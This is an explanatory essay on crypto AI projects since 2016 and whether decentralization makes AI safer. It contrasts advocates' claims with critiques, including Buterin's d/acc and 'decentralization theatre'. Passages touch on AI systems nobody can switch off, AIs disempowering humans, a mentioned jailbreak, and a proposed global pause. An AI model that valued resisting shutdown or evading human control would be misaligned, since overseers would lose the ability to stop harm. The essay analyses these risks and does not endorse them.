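# What crypto projects promising decentralized and safe AI have delivered since 2016

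## What crypto AI projects are and how they developed from 2016

Crypto-native AI projects are artificial-intelligence projects that run their funding, payments or governance through their own token or blockchain. They began to appear around 2016. Some run marketplaces where developers sell AI services or data. Others pay strangers to compete at AI tasks, and a few now train language models on internet-connected computers belonging to many different owners. Their founders want AI that no single company controls, and many have said such AI would also be safer or more beneficial.

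The wish for systems without a controlling company predates these projects. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, trace it to the "cypherpunk" tradition, which also produced encrypted messaging and the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Its followers value systems that anyone can join and that need no trusted middleman. Bitcoin applied the idea to money, and the AI projects borrowed both the idea and most of the technology.

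### The basic terms

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the US standards agency NIST, defines blockchains as ledgers that resist tampering and make it detectable, usually with no bank, company or government in charge. People can add transactions, but under normal operation nobody can remove them. The computers follow a fixed procedure for agreeing on the order of transactions, so that every reader sees the same record and nobody can spend the same coin twice.

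A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. Every computer that checks the blockchain also runs the program and has to reach the same result, so no single operator can refuse to carry out the contract. For instance, a contract can hold a buyer's money and release it when the network records a delivery.

A token is a tradable digital unit recorded on a blockchain. In AI projects, one token tends to have several uses, as Wu observed in *Where AI meets blockchain* (2026): customers pay with it, workers earn it, and investors buy it hoping its price will rise. Token prices are therefore hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that customers want the service or only that traders expect other traders to buy. The mix of uses also complicates regulation. In March 2026 two US agencies, the SEC and the CFTC, issued joint guidance that sorts tokens into five categories, but a token can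 move from one category to another as its main use changes.

In a token sale, or initial coin offering (ICO), a project raises money by selling newly created tokens to the public, often before it has a product. These sales could raise large sums very quickly. For example, the web-browser company Brave raised $35 million in 30 seconds (Ingram, 2017, *Startup Raises $35 Million in 30 Seconds With Crypto-Currency Offering*).

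Stake is the tokens that a holder locks up in return for rewards or voting weight. Many networks destroy or confiscate part of the stake if its owner cheats, a penalty known as slashing. Stake therefore works like a security deposit, but it deters only cheating that the network can detect.

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, keeps its rules and treasury in smart contracts and makes decisions by vote. *What is a DAO?*, a guide on the Ethereum blockchain's website, describes this as a way for strangers to pool money without a chief executive who could spend it on a whim. Votes usually count in proportion to tokens held, so the largest holders have the most power. Allen and colleagues add that many members do not vote.

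Often a vote does not move the money automatically. Many DAOs keep their funds in a multisig, a blockchain account that acts only when a set number of named key holders sign, so voters depend on these people to carry out their decisions. The Ethereum guide describes wallets shared by 5 to 20 trusted members. Many DAOs also have a security council, another multisig whose members can overturn a vote if they suspect fraud or a takeover.

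### Why the AI runs off-chain

Smart contracts are poorly suited to running large AI models because every validating computer has to repeat every computation. Networks charge a fee, called gas, to keep the load down. This is workable for adding up votes, but DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), needs about 16 high-end H100 chips just to answer questions, according to Allen and colleagues. Training a large model can take tens of thousands of chips working in parallel, and no network could have every validator repeat that work.

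The projects run their AI off-chain, on ordinary computers, and use the blockchain for payments, votes and scores. A smart contract can pay for a job when someone reports it done, but it cannot inspect the work.

A provider can use certain cryptographic methods to prove that it ran a given program on a given input. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip, can sign a statement that the program ran on that input. On Nvidia's chips, the sealed mode adds less than 7% overhead for a small model and almost none for larger ones. Both methods show which program produced an output, but not whether the output was good or the program was safe to run. To pay for quality, a network still needs a person or another program to judge the output.

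### Five kinds of project

**AI service marketplaces** connect developers of AI programs with people who want to use them. The best-known example is SingularityNET, led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. A developer lists a service, such as image recognition, and sets a price per use in the project's token, AGIX (originally AGI). A smart contract holds the buyer's payment until the service is delivered. The program itself runs on the developer's servers.

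**Data markets** sell access to datasets. On Ocean Protocol, each dataset has its own token, which gives the holder access to the data. The publisher can fix the token's price or let a formula adjust it to demand. Data is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its quality without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they may no longer need to pay. They can also copy and resell it. To address this, Ocean offers a feature called Compute-to-Data, which lets buyers send an algorithm to run on the owner's server, so the data never leaves.

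**Agent networks** provide infrastructure for software agents, which are programs that act on behalf of a person or firm. Fetch.ai builds tools that let agents find each other, make deals and pay in its token, FET. Crypto is useful here because a program can hold a blockchain wallet without opening a bank account. It is less clear that agents need a project's own token. Wu found that most agents transact in stablecoins, which hold a steady value against the dollar, because they need predictable prices and the projects' own tokens are too volatile.

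**Reward networks** pay for AI work with newly created tokens, known as emissions. The largest, Bittensor, consists of separate markets, called subnets, each with its own task and scoring rules. Miners do the task, validators score their work, and the network distributes its token, TAO, according to the scores. One subnet, run by the mining company Foundry, paid miners to predict the S&P 500 stock index during trading hours. Bittensor miners can earn a living without a buyer for their work, provided that validators approve it and TAO keeps its price, whereas in a marketplace like SingularityNET the money comes from buyers. Numerai, an older project with a similar design, is a hedge fund that rewards outside data scientists for stock-market predictions, which they back with a stake in its token, NMR.

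**Training networks** attempt the most demanding job, building a language model from scratch on machines owned by many parties. Templar does this as a subnet of Bittensor, so it is also a reward network. Psyche, from the company Nous Research, coordinates its training runs through a smart contract on the Solana blockchain.

Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI, give the basic recipe for training without a central server. Each machine *j* holds a copy θⱼ of the model's parameters. It measures the copy's error Lⱼ on its own data, adjusts the copy a little to reduce that error, and sends the result to its neighbors. Each machine *i* then replaces its copy with a weighted average of the copies it receives:

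θᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (θⱼ − η∇Lⱼ(θⱼ))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment, ∇Lⱼ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight that machine *i* gives to machine *j*. All the copies settle on the same best answer under certain conditions, one of which is that the error, plotted against the parameters, has the shape of a single smooth bowl. A language model's error does not have that shape, so there is no mathematical guarantee that the method will work, and the builders have to test it. They also have to move very large files over home and office internet connections and deal with participants who send in junk to collect the reward.

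Some groups work on the same engineering problem but were not built around a token. The main ones are Prime Intellect and Pluralis, both venture-funded companies. They are a useful comparison because where they do as well as the token projects, the token cannot have made the difference. Federated learning is an older, related technique in which phones or hospitals train on their own data and send only the model updates to a central server, whose operator remains in charge.

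### From AI DAOs to training runs

Trent McConaghy made an early proposal for joining AI to blockchains in his 2016 essay "AI DAOs, and Three Paths to Get There". He had spent nearly twenty years in AI research and would later found Ocean Protocol. The excerpts in *AI DAOs Part I II* describe an "ArtDAO", a program that generates pictures, sells them for cryptocurrency, keeps the proceeds and repeats, without needing a human owner. The same year, TheDAO, the first prominent DAO, raised about $160 million for a venture fund with no managers, according to *Not-So-Smart Blockchain Contracts and Artificial Responsibility*. McConaghy suggested that its token holders hand their votes to a program, which could start by approving every proposal and later use a neural network.

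In the essay, McConaghy lists "the possibility that humans can't control them once they're going" among the things that set AI DAOs apart from ordinary AI. McConaghy also concedes that running the art generator on Ethereum could cost too much, and already proposes running it off-chain, on computers rented from Amazon or a decentralized equivalent. *Autonomous Building Cyber-Physical Systems Using Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2024) credits McConaghy with the idea of combining AI and DAOs, and *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) still cites the essay.

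Crypto AI projects then raised money in the token-sale boom. In December 2017 SingularityNET sold $36 million of tokens in under a minute. According to its press release, carried by FinSMEs (2017), demand was $361 million and the project had capped each person's contribution. In March 2018 the Singapore non-profit behind Ocean raised 16 million euros in a sale before launch. Its founder, Bruce Pon, told CoinDesk (2019) that Ocean held the tokens back at the time to stay within US securities law. Buyers in both sales were paying for a plan, so the sums measure enthusiasm and are little evidence of use.

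Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves dates the idea for the project to 2015. Bitcoin had by then gotten strangers to assemble enormous computing power, which suggested that the same incentives might work for AI. The crypto investment firm Polychain incubated the project in 2019, and the network started in 2021. *VCs are pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into Bittensor* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that the network held no public token sale, set aside no reserve for early backers, and issued its token, TAO, only to those who mined it. Even so, by April 2024 Polychain held around $200 million of TAO, and the Digital Currency Group, another crypto investor, held around $100 million.

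The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew investors to AI, and traders looked for tokens with AI in the description. TAO rose by more than 1,000% in less than a year. Schwartz also noted that some observers dismissed it as a "memecoin", a token people buy because of a joke or a fad, while Steeves maintained that the network was becoming a serious rival to OpenAI and Google. In March 2024 Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean announced plans to merge their tokens, and they completed the $7.5 billion deal that summer as the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Ocean had left by October 2025.

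Most recently, some of the projects have begun training language models, as the big AI companies do. In November 2024 Prime Intellect finished a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over several countries, and in May 2025 Psyche began training a 40-billion-parameter model. In early 2026 more than 70 independent operators trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, through Templar. Wu calls this the largest decentralized effort of its kind to date.

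### How big the sector is

In May 2026 Wu put the combined market value of AI and decentralized-computing tokens at roughly 1–2% of the whole crypto market, though they were the fastest-growing category of token. Bittensor was the largest at $3.4 billion, ahead of Render, which rents out graphics chips, at $900 million. The agent platform Virtuals was worth $500 million to $800 million, and Olas, another agent project, was worth $10 million. Bittensor's value was slightly below the $3.7 billion that Schwartz gave for April 2024, despite two years of growth in AI at large.

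Market value, the token price multiplied by the number of tokens, reflects what investors expect. Revenue is a closer measure of use. Bittensor's whole network took in $43 million in the first quarter of 2026. Machine counts deserve more suspicion than either measure. The computing network io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but only 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day, and fake sign-ups in 2024 had inflated the total. Wu notes that no independent body checks such numbers.

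### Four senses of "decentralized"

Almost every project in the field describes itself as decentralized, and the word covers at least four separate claims.

- **Participation: who may take part.** A network is permissionless if anyone who meets the technical requirements can join, with no approved list.
- **Hardware: where the machines sit, and whose they are.** The computers may belong to many owners in many places, or to one company or cloud provider.
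- **Rules: who can change them.** Somebody can alter the code, the rewards or the membership. It may be a broad vote, a founder, or five people with keys to a multisig.
- **Ownership: who owns the results.** The results include the trained model, the data and any income they bring.

A project can be decentralized in one of these senses and centralized in another. Grass, a network that collects web pages for AI training, lets ordinary people contribute their spare internet bandwidth. It pays them on a fixed scale, and the Grass Foundation deals with the corporate customers, so the commercial terms are set centrally. An AI company that trains a model across data centers on three continents has spread out its hardware but kept full control. This is usually called distributed training, whereas in decentralized training the machines belong to many parties. Anyone can download a model from Sentient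 GRID, a market for AI models, but the model works properly only with a signature that its owner charges for.

Decentralization in the hardware sense is easy to overrate, because businesses built on a blockchain can still depend on a single cloud provider. When Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, Wu notes, the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood went down within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum, which run on many separate machines, kept running.

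Researchers have not settled on one definition either. Lui and colleagues use five measures (data, computing, model ownership, incentives and governance) and count a system as decentralized AI if it meets "some or all" of them. A project could therefore qualify by leaving data with its owners, even if one firm decides everything else. Allen and colleagues set a stricter test, which requires that no single party or small group can exert meaningful control. They reviewed the markets for data and models and found that most used decentralized technology to handle payments, and that it was unclear what else decentralization changed.

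### Alignment and governance

Alignment concerns whether what an AI system tries to do matches what its users and society intend. Governance concerns who makes decisions about the system, such as who picks the training data, approves a release or changes the rewards. A system can easily have decentralized governance without being aligned, or be aligned without decentralized governance. A company with a single all-powerful owner could train an honest and careful model, while ten thousand token holders could vote for a model that helps them cheat other people. The token holders could also vote for an honest model and get a dishonest one, because training does not reliably produce what the trainers ask for.

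They overlap in the choice of a model's values, which someone has to make. Allen and colleagues consider this choice better suited to public input than technical ones, such as the number of layers in a network. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, which involved the AI company Anthropic, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model to follow. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias than one trained on the standard set. This result supports wider participation, but it isn't evidence for or against crypto, because the method needs no token or blockchain.

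A blockchain could make votes enforceable. When a DAO votes to change a smart contract, the change can take effect automatically. A vote about an AI model does not, because the model runs off-chain and its developers must choose to comply. Allen and colleagues describe a possible fix in which developers put up a stake and lose it unless they prove that they trained the model as the voters decided. The methods for proving this are still far from working on the most advanced models. Even a perfect proof would show only that the developers had followed the agreed procedure. Testing would still be needed to determine whether the resulting model had the intended values.

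## The case that decentralization makes AI safer

Most advocates of decentralized AI start from the danger that a company can use an obedient model to spy on customers or shut out competitors. Making the model more obedient doesn't remove this danger, because it lets the owner do more with the model. They reason that if nobody owns the system, nobody can turn it against everyone else.

Many of them also expect a decentralized system to behave better than a company's. SingularityNET and Bittensor set out versions of this case in their whitepapers, the founding documents that describe a crypto project's aims and design. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, shares much of their outlook but doubts that decentralization is enough, as he explains in the essay *d/acc* (2025).

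The case consists of five claims: that no single owner can misuse the system, that token rewards steer work toward good ends, that open records let outsiders check what happens, that wide participation brings in a wider range of values, and that a network without a center survives attempts to take it over or shut it down. Each claim rests on a different premise, so one can be true even if the others are false.

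### What SingularityNET and Bittensor promised

SingularityNET's first whitepaper, from 2017, describes an economy in which AI programs buy services from one another. For instance, a program summarizing a foreign-language video could pay one program for a transcript and another for a translation. In passages quoted by Bitcoin Magazine, the project promised to offer AI agents "from day one" and counted on open design and economic incentives after that. Its founders, including Ben Goertzel, hoped the programs would also learn from each other and thought this could be one of the biggest breakthroughs in the history of AI.

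In the second whitepaper, SingularityNET (2019) made explicit promises about safety. It wrote that AI's benefits should be "shared by all" instead of going only to a few powerful institutions, which is a question of governance. It also set a key goal for alignment, that the technology be "benevolent by human standards", and said the network's design would reward "beneficial players".

The same whitepaper describes a more direct attempt to make AI benevolent, a program called Loving AI. The team planned to extend a pilot that used Sophia, a humanoid robot with an expressive face, and during 2019 to give the robot a working model of the thoughts, feelings and intentions of the person in front of it. SingularityNET considered such a model necessary for the robot to "genuinely express unconditional love", and hoped the robot would eventually feel love too. A single laboratory could pursue this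 goal without a token or a blockchain.

According to Built on Cardano, a guide to projects on the Cardano blockchain, the SingularityNET Foundation would oversee the network at first. Its founding members included Hanson Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, and the OpenCog Foundation, which builds open-source AI software. In the early phases, token holders would make most major decisions, while the foundation provided "high-level stewardship" and ran daily operations. The project hoped to become a true decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) later. Until then, the public would have to trust a central body to give up its power as promised.

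SingularityNET's supporters also argued for decentralization on grounds of fairness. A journal article that uses the project as its case study, and whose abstract the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, argues that many businesses need AI but lack the capital to build it, while independent developers lack visibility and income. The article predicts that this uneven playing field will harm humanity and proposes a "distributed, decentralized, and democratized market" as another path for AI. In 2024, the project and its partners named their token merger the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which suggests how powerful they expected the technology to become.

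Bittensor's argument is more economic. In the network's whitepaper, *BitTensor*, Rao, Steeves and colleagues (2020) blame centralization on how researchers measure AI. Developers compete on benchmarks, standard tests that give a single score, and the best score wins everything. Winning takes a very large model, which an engineer working alone cannot afford, so a few large corporations end up controlling access to the best AI. They propose a market that pays for any useful contribution, including those from small or old models that would never top a benchmark.

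### No single owner can misuse the system

The argument that decentralization makes AI safer is about governance. To misuse an AI system on a large scale, someone must be able to direct it, as a company's executives can, or a government that pressures them. If control is spread over thousands of people with different interests, a would-be abuser has to win over many of them, and some will refuse or raise the alarm. The blockchain is meant to keep any one party from controlling the system. The Innovator (2017) explained SingularityNET's structure this way in an article that drew on its co-founder Simone Giacomelli.

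Fear of an AI monopoly seems widespread, at least among people who follow the subject. In each of nine Twitter polls that Buterin ran in 2023, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single company, government or international body control it. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, calls the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal". The respondents were self-selected and probably included many crypto enthusiasts, so the polls aren't good evidence of what the wider public thinks.

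Some people conclude that many companies should develop many AIs, so that none becomes far more powerful than the rest. They hope the systems would then keep each other in check, even if all of them became superintelligent. Buterin has pointed out that markets do not by themselves preserve the balance this requires, and that people have to work at it deliberately.

Advocates also argue against putting a trusted authority in charge. Buterin says too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best, according to the crypto news outlet Unchained. He argues that central authorities are often the source of the risk, and cites the Covid pandemic. Research funded by several major governments may have started it, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of the pandemic remains disputed,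 but the point about the WHO does not depend on it. Buterin expects a similar problem with AI regulation, because he thinks militaries are the most likely builders of a catastrophic superintelligence and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

The argument that decentralization makes AI safer assumes that control over both the rules and the machines is really dispersed. It also assumes that misuse by one powerful owner is a greater danger than misuse by users. If a network is open to anyone and has no owner who could abuse it, there may also be nobody to refuse a customer who wants help with a cyberattack.

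### Token rewards steer work toward good ends

Of the five claims, this one is the most directly relevant to alignment. A company pays its staff to build whatever makes it money. A network could instead create tokens and pay them to people whose work benefits others. If the payments are large enough, developers will compete to do beneficial work. Rao and colleagues quote the investor Charlie Munger's "iron rule" that "you get what you reward for".

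Their whitepaper shows how such a system might work. Each participant, or peer, runs an AI model and holds some stake. The models use each other's outputs as inputs, and each peer scores the others by how much their outputs help. The network then computes a rank for every peer *j*:

rⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ sᵢ

Here wᵢⱼ is the score that peer *i* gives to peer *j*, and sᵢ is peer *i*'s stake. If one peer with 60 tokens gives you a score of 0.5 and another with 40 tokens gives you 0.25, your rank is 60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.25 = 40. The network issues new tokens in proportion to rank. These tokens add to a peer's stake, so earning a high rank also gives a peer's scores more weight in later rankings.

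A peer's score is supposed to reflect how much worse the other models would perform without it. Rao and colleagues estimate this by setting the peer's output to zero and calculating how much the other models' errors would grow. The measure is attractive because no central judge has to decide which task matters. A model that handles only medieval Latin can earn tokens if it helps other models make fewer mistakes.

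However, a model can be informative without being benevolent. A model that writes excellent scam emails could help its neighbors predict text and earn a high rank, because the ranking formula has no term for the effect on people outside the network. SingularityNET's promise to reward "beneficial players" goes further, but keeping it requires someone to decide who is beneficial.

The argument therefore assumes that the network can measure good conduct and that its payments follow the measurement. Munger's rule applies to bad measures too, so a network that rewards work that only looks good will get more of that work. Advocates can fairly reply that companies have the same problem, since they also pay for things that are easy to count. Tokens let many more people respond to an incentive, which increases both the benefit of a good measure and the harm of a bad one.

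### Open records allow checking

Outsiders mostly learn only what a company chooses to disclose about how it decides what to train and whom to pay. On a public blockchain, anyone can see every payment and vote, so an outsider can check without permission whether one participant is collecting half of the rewards or a single wallet is deciding the votes. This helps with governance, and it would also help with alignment if the records showed how a model was trained or how it behaves.

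To make AI safer, blockchain records must cover the facts that matter for safety, and the entries must be true. A blockchain preserves false entries as permanently as true ones. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, calling the calculation of the scores "non-auditable" because nobody can check a peer's scoring without access to its model's parameters, which are not on the blockchain. They expect most participants, if not all, to report whatever scores raise their own rank.

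A group of peers could also form what the whitepaper calls a cabal and give each other high scores for worthless work. The proposed defense is to multiply each peer's rank by a measure of trust. In the whitepaper's worked example, trust depends on the share of all stake, *p*, that stands behind a peer:

trust = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5)))

A peer backed by 90% of the stake keeps about 98% of its rank, one backed by 50% keeps half, and one backed by 10% keeps about 2%. Rao and colleagues simulated a contest between an honest group with 51% of the stake and a cabal with 49%. In every round the network created new tokens equal to a tenth of the existing supply and split them according to rank times trust. After 100 rounds the cabal's share had fallen to about 0.01%.

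The simulation doesn't show that the mechanism protects honest participants, because the two groups differ only in their names and starting stakes. If the cabal began with 51%, the same calculation would reduce the honest group to 0.01%. The mechanism favors whichever group holds most of the stake and assumes that this group is honest. The whitepaper acknowledges this limit and promises resistance only to cabals that hold less than half of the stake.

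Newer proposals would replace the scores with cryptographic proof. *PoGO* (2025) describes a blockchain on which participants prove that they have made progress in training a model. It uses Merkle proofs, which let a checker confirm that a piece of data belongs to a larger file without having the whole file. The paper contrasts this with Bittensor, where a peer's usefulness depends on feedback that dishonest neighbors can coordinate. Proof of training would make it much harder to get paid for doing nothing, but a participant training a harmful model could supply the same proof.

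### Wide participation brings in wider values

A few hundred people at a handful of companies make most of the decisions about how leading AI models should behave, and they tend to live in the same places and have similar educations. Advocates of decentralization argue that if people everywhere could build, own and govern AI, it would reflect a much broader range of human values. SingularityNET's plan to let token holders decide major matters follows this reasoning.

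The claim that decentralized governance makes AI better aligned assumes that the participants resemble the people the AI will affect, and that their participation changes how the AI behaves.

Token voting makes it hard to satisfy the first condition. One person with a million tokens outvotes 999 people with a thousand tokens each. People who own no tokens have no vote, although the AI may affect them just as much. Even if every holder voted, the result would represent the views of the project's investors.

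Bittensor's whitepaper describes another kind of variety, in what models can do. Because the market can pay for many different abilities, Rao and colleagues expect small, unusual and outdated models to find niches where they are worth running. That would be useful, and it might make AI less dependent on a few designs. But models with different abilities could still all have the same disregard for the people they deal with.

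Buterin has proposed a more careful design for combining many people's judgment, called deep funding, which divides money among projects that benefit the public. It assumes that people are bad at big questions. In one study, respondents offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. So deep funding asks jurors small questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to a certain result, and by how much.

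Buterin summarizes the idea as "Open market of AIs as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". Each juror answers only a few random questions and can take time over them. Anyone may then submit an AI model that tries to answer the rest. The system combines the models, weighting them so that the overall result best matches the jurors' answers.

This design comes closer than token voting to what the claim requires, because the jurors' judgments determine the outcome and a rich participant cannot simply buy a larger share of the decision. Anyone can submit an AI model, but the models count only insofar as they agree with the human jurors. Still, somebody has to choose the jurors. Buterin also designed the method to distribute grants, so using it to decide how a language model should behave would go beyond its original purpose.

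### A network survives capture or closure

The last claim is that a decentralized network is more resilient than a company. A company has an address, executives and bank accounts, so a court or a government can stop it. It may also go bankrupt or be sold to a worse owner. When thousands of independent operators run a network, the rest can carry on if some leave. Giacomelli told The Innovator that SingularityNET would be a "resilient, self-organizing economy", in which any participant could request work from any other.

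Bittensor's whitepaper, by Rao and colleagues, describes a way to keep services running when some models go offline. A small "student" model learns to imitate the rest of the network, a technique called distillation, and the missing models' neighbors can use the imitation in their place. The design also requires participants to keep making transactions to maintain their position, so an attacker who gained control would have to keep paying to hold it.

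A network that could survive attempts to shut it down may still be vulnerable to capture. Losing half of its computers might barely affect it, but if voting weight is for sale, someone could take it over by buying enough tokens. The 51% simulation shows how quickly a majority could then displace everyone else.

This is a claim about governance, not about making the AI itself safer. It assumes that operators hold complete copies of the models and have the hardware and the will to keep running them. Keeping the system running is a safety benefit only if the system is worth preserving. The resilience that stops a bad government from shutting down a good system would also stop a good government from shutting down a dangerous one, which leads to the objection that nobody could switch it off.

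### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Advocates got their best recent evidence on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government used export-control rules, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States and to the company's own foreign employees.

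The CADE Project noted in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably tell in real time which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. They did not return until July 1, according to the legal publication Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

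The price of one decentralized-AI token rose by about 30% within twelve hours of the news. In *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?*, an article for the crypto news site Brave New Coin, Jones (2026) called the sequence of events "the entire argument for decentralized AI" and said a hundred-page whitepaper could not make the case more clearly.

The reason for the order strengthens the advocates' case. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration of the technique and found that it revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If Anthropic is right, officials removed a product with hundreds of millions of users for a weak reason, and the company could only comply and object. But Anthropic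 is an interested party, and the government had not published its evidence.

The episode does show that a central provider is a single point of failure for access. One letter to one company cut off users worldwide from two leading models in an evening. The company disagreed with the order but obeyed because it had offices and staff within the government's reach, so users can lose access even when the provider is neither malicious nor incompetent. Similar orders may follow. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

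No decentralized network received such an order, so it is harder to tell whether one would have done better. Operators in the United States would have faced the same law, and a network that depended on them might have slowed down or stopped. The jump in the token's price shows that traders expected more interest in decentralized AI, but not how well a network would withstand legal pressure.

It is also doubtful that users needed a blockchain to keep their access. They could have kept running Fable 5 if they had already downloaded its parameters and had the hardware for it. Publishing parameters does not require a token, as DeepSeek showed when it released R1 for anyone to download. Part of the damage occurred because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and so could not keep the models available to Americans. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need such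 checks. The checks would reduce the disruption from the next order but increase surveillance of users.

The withdrawal was harmful only if the models were safe enough to leave running. If Fable 5 had been helping people attack hospitals, the same letter would have protected the public. Anthropic objected to the procedure, but it wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Advocates of decentralization can cite the episode as evidence that governments use this power badly, but they would need a further argument to show that nobody should have it.

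### Buterin's alternative and his reservations

Buterin agrees with the advocates about concentrated power but proposes a different response, which he calls d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, without handing more power to a central authority. Examples include vaccines that anyone can manufacture, better indoor air, and software that mathematicians can prove free of certain flaws. He first set out the idea in a 2023 essay responding to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto in favor of rapid technological progress. The Center for AI Safety explained in *AISN #27* that the essay treats AI as a possible exception to the rule that technology is good for humanity.

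Defense matters in this argument because it affects what kind of government people can have. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin compares an island power with the peoples of the Mongolian steppe. The sea protects the islanders, so they are free to value freedom and trade. On the open steppe, everyone has to conquer or be conquered. If AI makes attack much easier than defense, the world becomes more like the steppe, and frightened people will accept a strong ruler who promises to protect them.

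Buterin therefore criticizes much of the "decentralized AI" movement for paying too little attention to defense. Spreading AI around may prevent one particular group from becoming dictators, but it leaves the world exposed to catastrophe if attacking is easy, and to someone who takes permanent control in the name of protection. It also has no good answer to the possibility that AIs disempower humans as a whole. That last objection is central to the safety case, because a world with thousands of AI owners could still lose control of the AIs.

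Buterin would reduce this danger by building AI as a tool that responds to a person, rather than AI that acts on its own for long periods. Legal liability could push developers in this direction. If users had to pay for the harm their AI caused, they would prefer systems they could control. Some users are anonymous or too poor to pay, so Buterin would consider making developers and companies that offer AI services liable as well. He also suggests holding people responsible when an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give everyone a reason to improve their security.

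If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a way of pausing AI worldwide. Large AI computers, but not consumer devices, would contain a chip that lets them run only if they receive signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. If any of the three refused, the computers would stop. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two while AI was becoming dangerous, to give people time to prepare.

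The signatures would apply to every machine or none, so the institutions could not shut down a rival's computers and keep their own running. It would also be difficult to exempt the military. The scheme works much like a familiar crypto technique, a multisig that requires every key holder to sign, and Buterin suggests that a blockchain could record the signatures. It would make AI easier to stop, which is the opposite of what the projects that promise resilience want.

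Buterin sees other uses for crypto in AI safety, such as privacy tools, secure hardware and new ways to fund public goods, none of which requires putting an AI system under the control of token holders. He also does not present liability or the pause as a lasting solution. AI that requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years, where rules for large machines would not apply, so the defenses would have to be ready by then.

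## The objections to decentralization as a safety strategy

Critics of decentralized AI make two objections that are easy to confuse because both concern who is in charge. The first is that the projects are decentralized in name only, because a few insiders still control the models, the data and the software upgrades. The second is that a network with nobody in charge would be dangerous, because powerful AI would spread to people who misuse it, nobody would answer for the damage, and nobody could switch the system off.

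Evidence for one objection often weakens the other. If a founder can easily halt a network, its claim to be decentralized looks false, but there is somewhat less reason to worry about runaway AI.

### Decentralized in name only

In the review *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (2025), Mafrur, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, uses the phrase "illusion of decentralized AI" for projects that look decentralized on paper while a small group controls the core operations. Such projects can have token voting, computers spread around the world, and branding that presents them as autonomous, while founders, venture investors or cloud companies may still decide how to train the models, where to host the data and when to change the software. Mafrur would judge a project by who governs its models, who provides its infrastructure, and whether ordinary members can take a meaningful part in development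 and oversight.

Mafrur compares ten AI tokens. Nine of the projects run most or all of their AI off-chain. The tenth, Cortex, runs AI models on its blockchain, but few developers use it.

Running models off-chain raises a problem of trust more than of control. Ten thousand strangers could each run a model on their own machines without any of them controlling the rest, though buyers would struggle to check their work.

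Mafrur addresses control more directly when discussing individual projects. Fetch.ai's foundation still had significant influence over its governance, and Numerai's process for selecting models was heavily centralized. Bittensor was open in principle, but the need for special hardware and machine-learning expertise kept many people out. These are brief assessments in a broad review, without counts of votes or key holders.

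Some insiders agree. When Covenant AI, one of Bittensor's most prominent developers, left in April 2026, its founder Sam Dare called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves disputed Dare's account.

If the illusion objection is correct, the project is in effect a company with a token. It isn't necessarily more dangerous than other companies, but it lacks the main safety advantage its advocates claim, which is that no single owner can misuse the system. Its users may also take fewer precautions because they believe no such owner exists.

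Advocates can reply that decentralization takes time because a young network needs people who can fix a serious bug overnight. SingularityNET said from the start that its foundation would hand over power later. Mafrur accepts part of this argument, noting that projects with a central foundation can upgrade fairly efficiently, while those without one may stall or split. Ethereum split when some of its users kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. But without an end date, outsiders can't tell whether a foundation's control is temporary. A project could address this doubt by publishing a list of the founders' powers and the date each will end.

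Supporters of decentralization can also say that partial decentralization is better than none. Mafrur agrees that blockchains make records easier to audit and payments harder to censor, even when the AI runs elsewhere. Allen and colleagues argue that blockchain communities have spent longer than AI developers working out how to share control of a valuable system, so AI developers could learn from their experiments.

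### Distributed and decentralized training

The danger objection applies mostly to networks that train or run powerful models. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) classify training runs by how many sites the computers are at and how many parties contribute them. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 alone at one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across many sites but controlled all of them, so this was distributed training. The paper's example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's model from November 2024.

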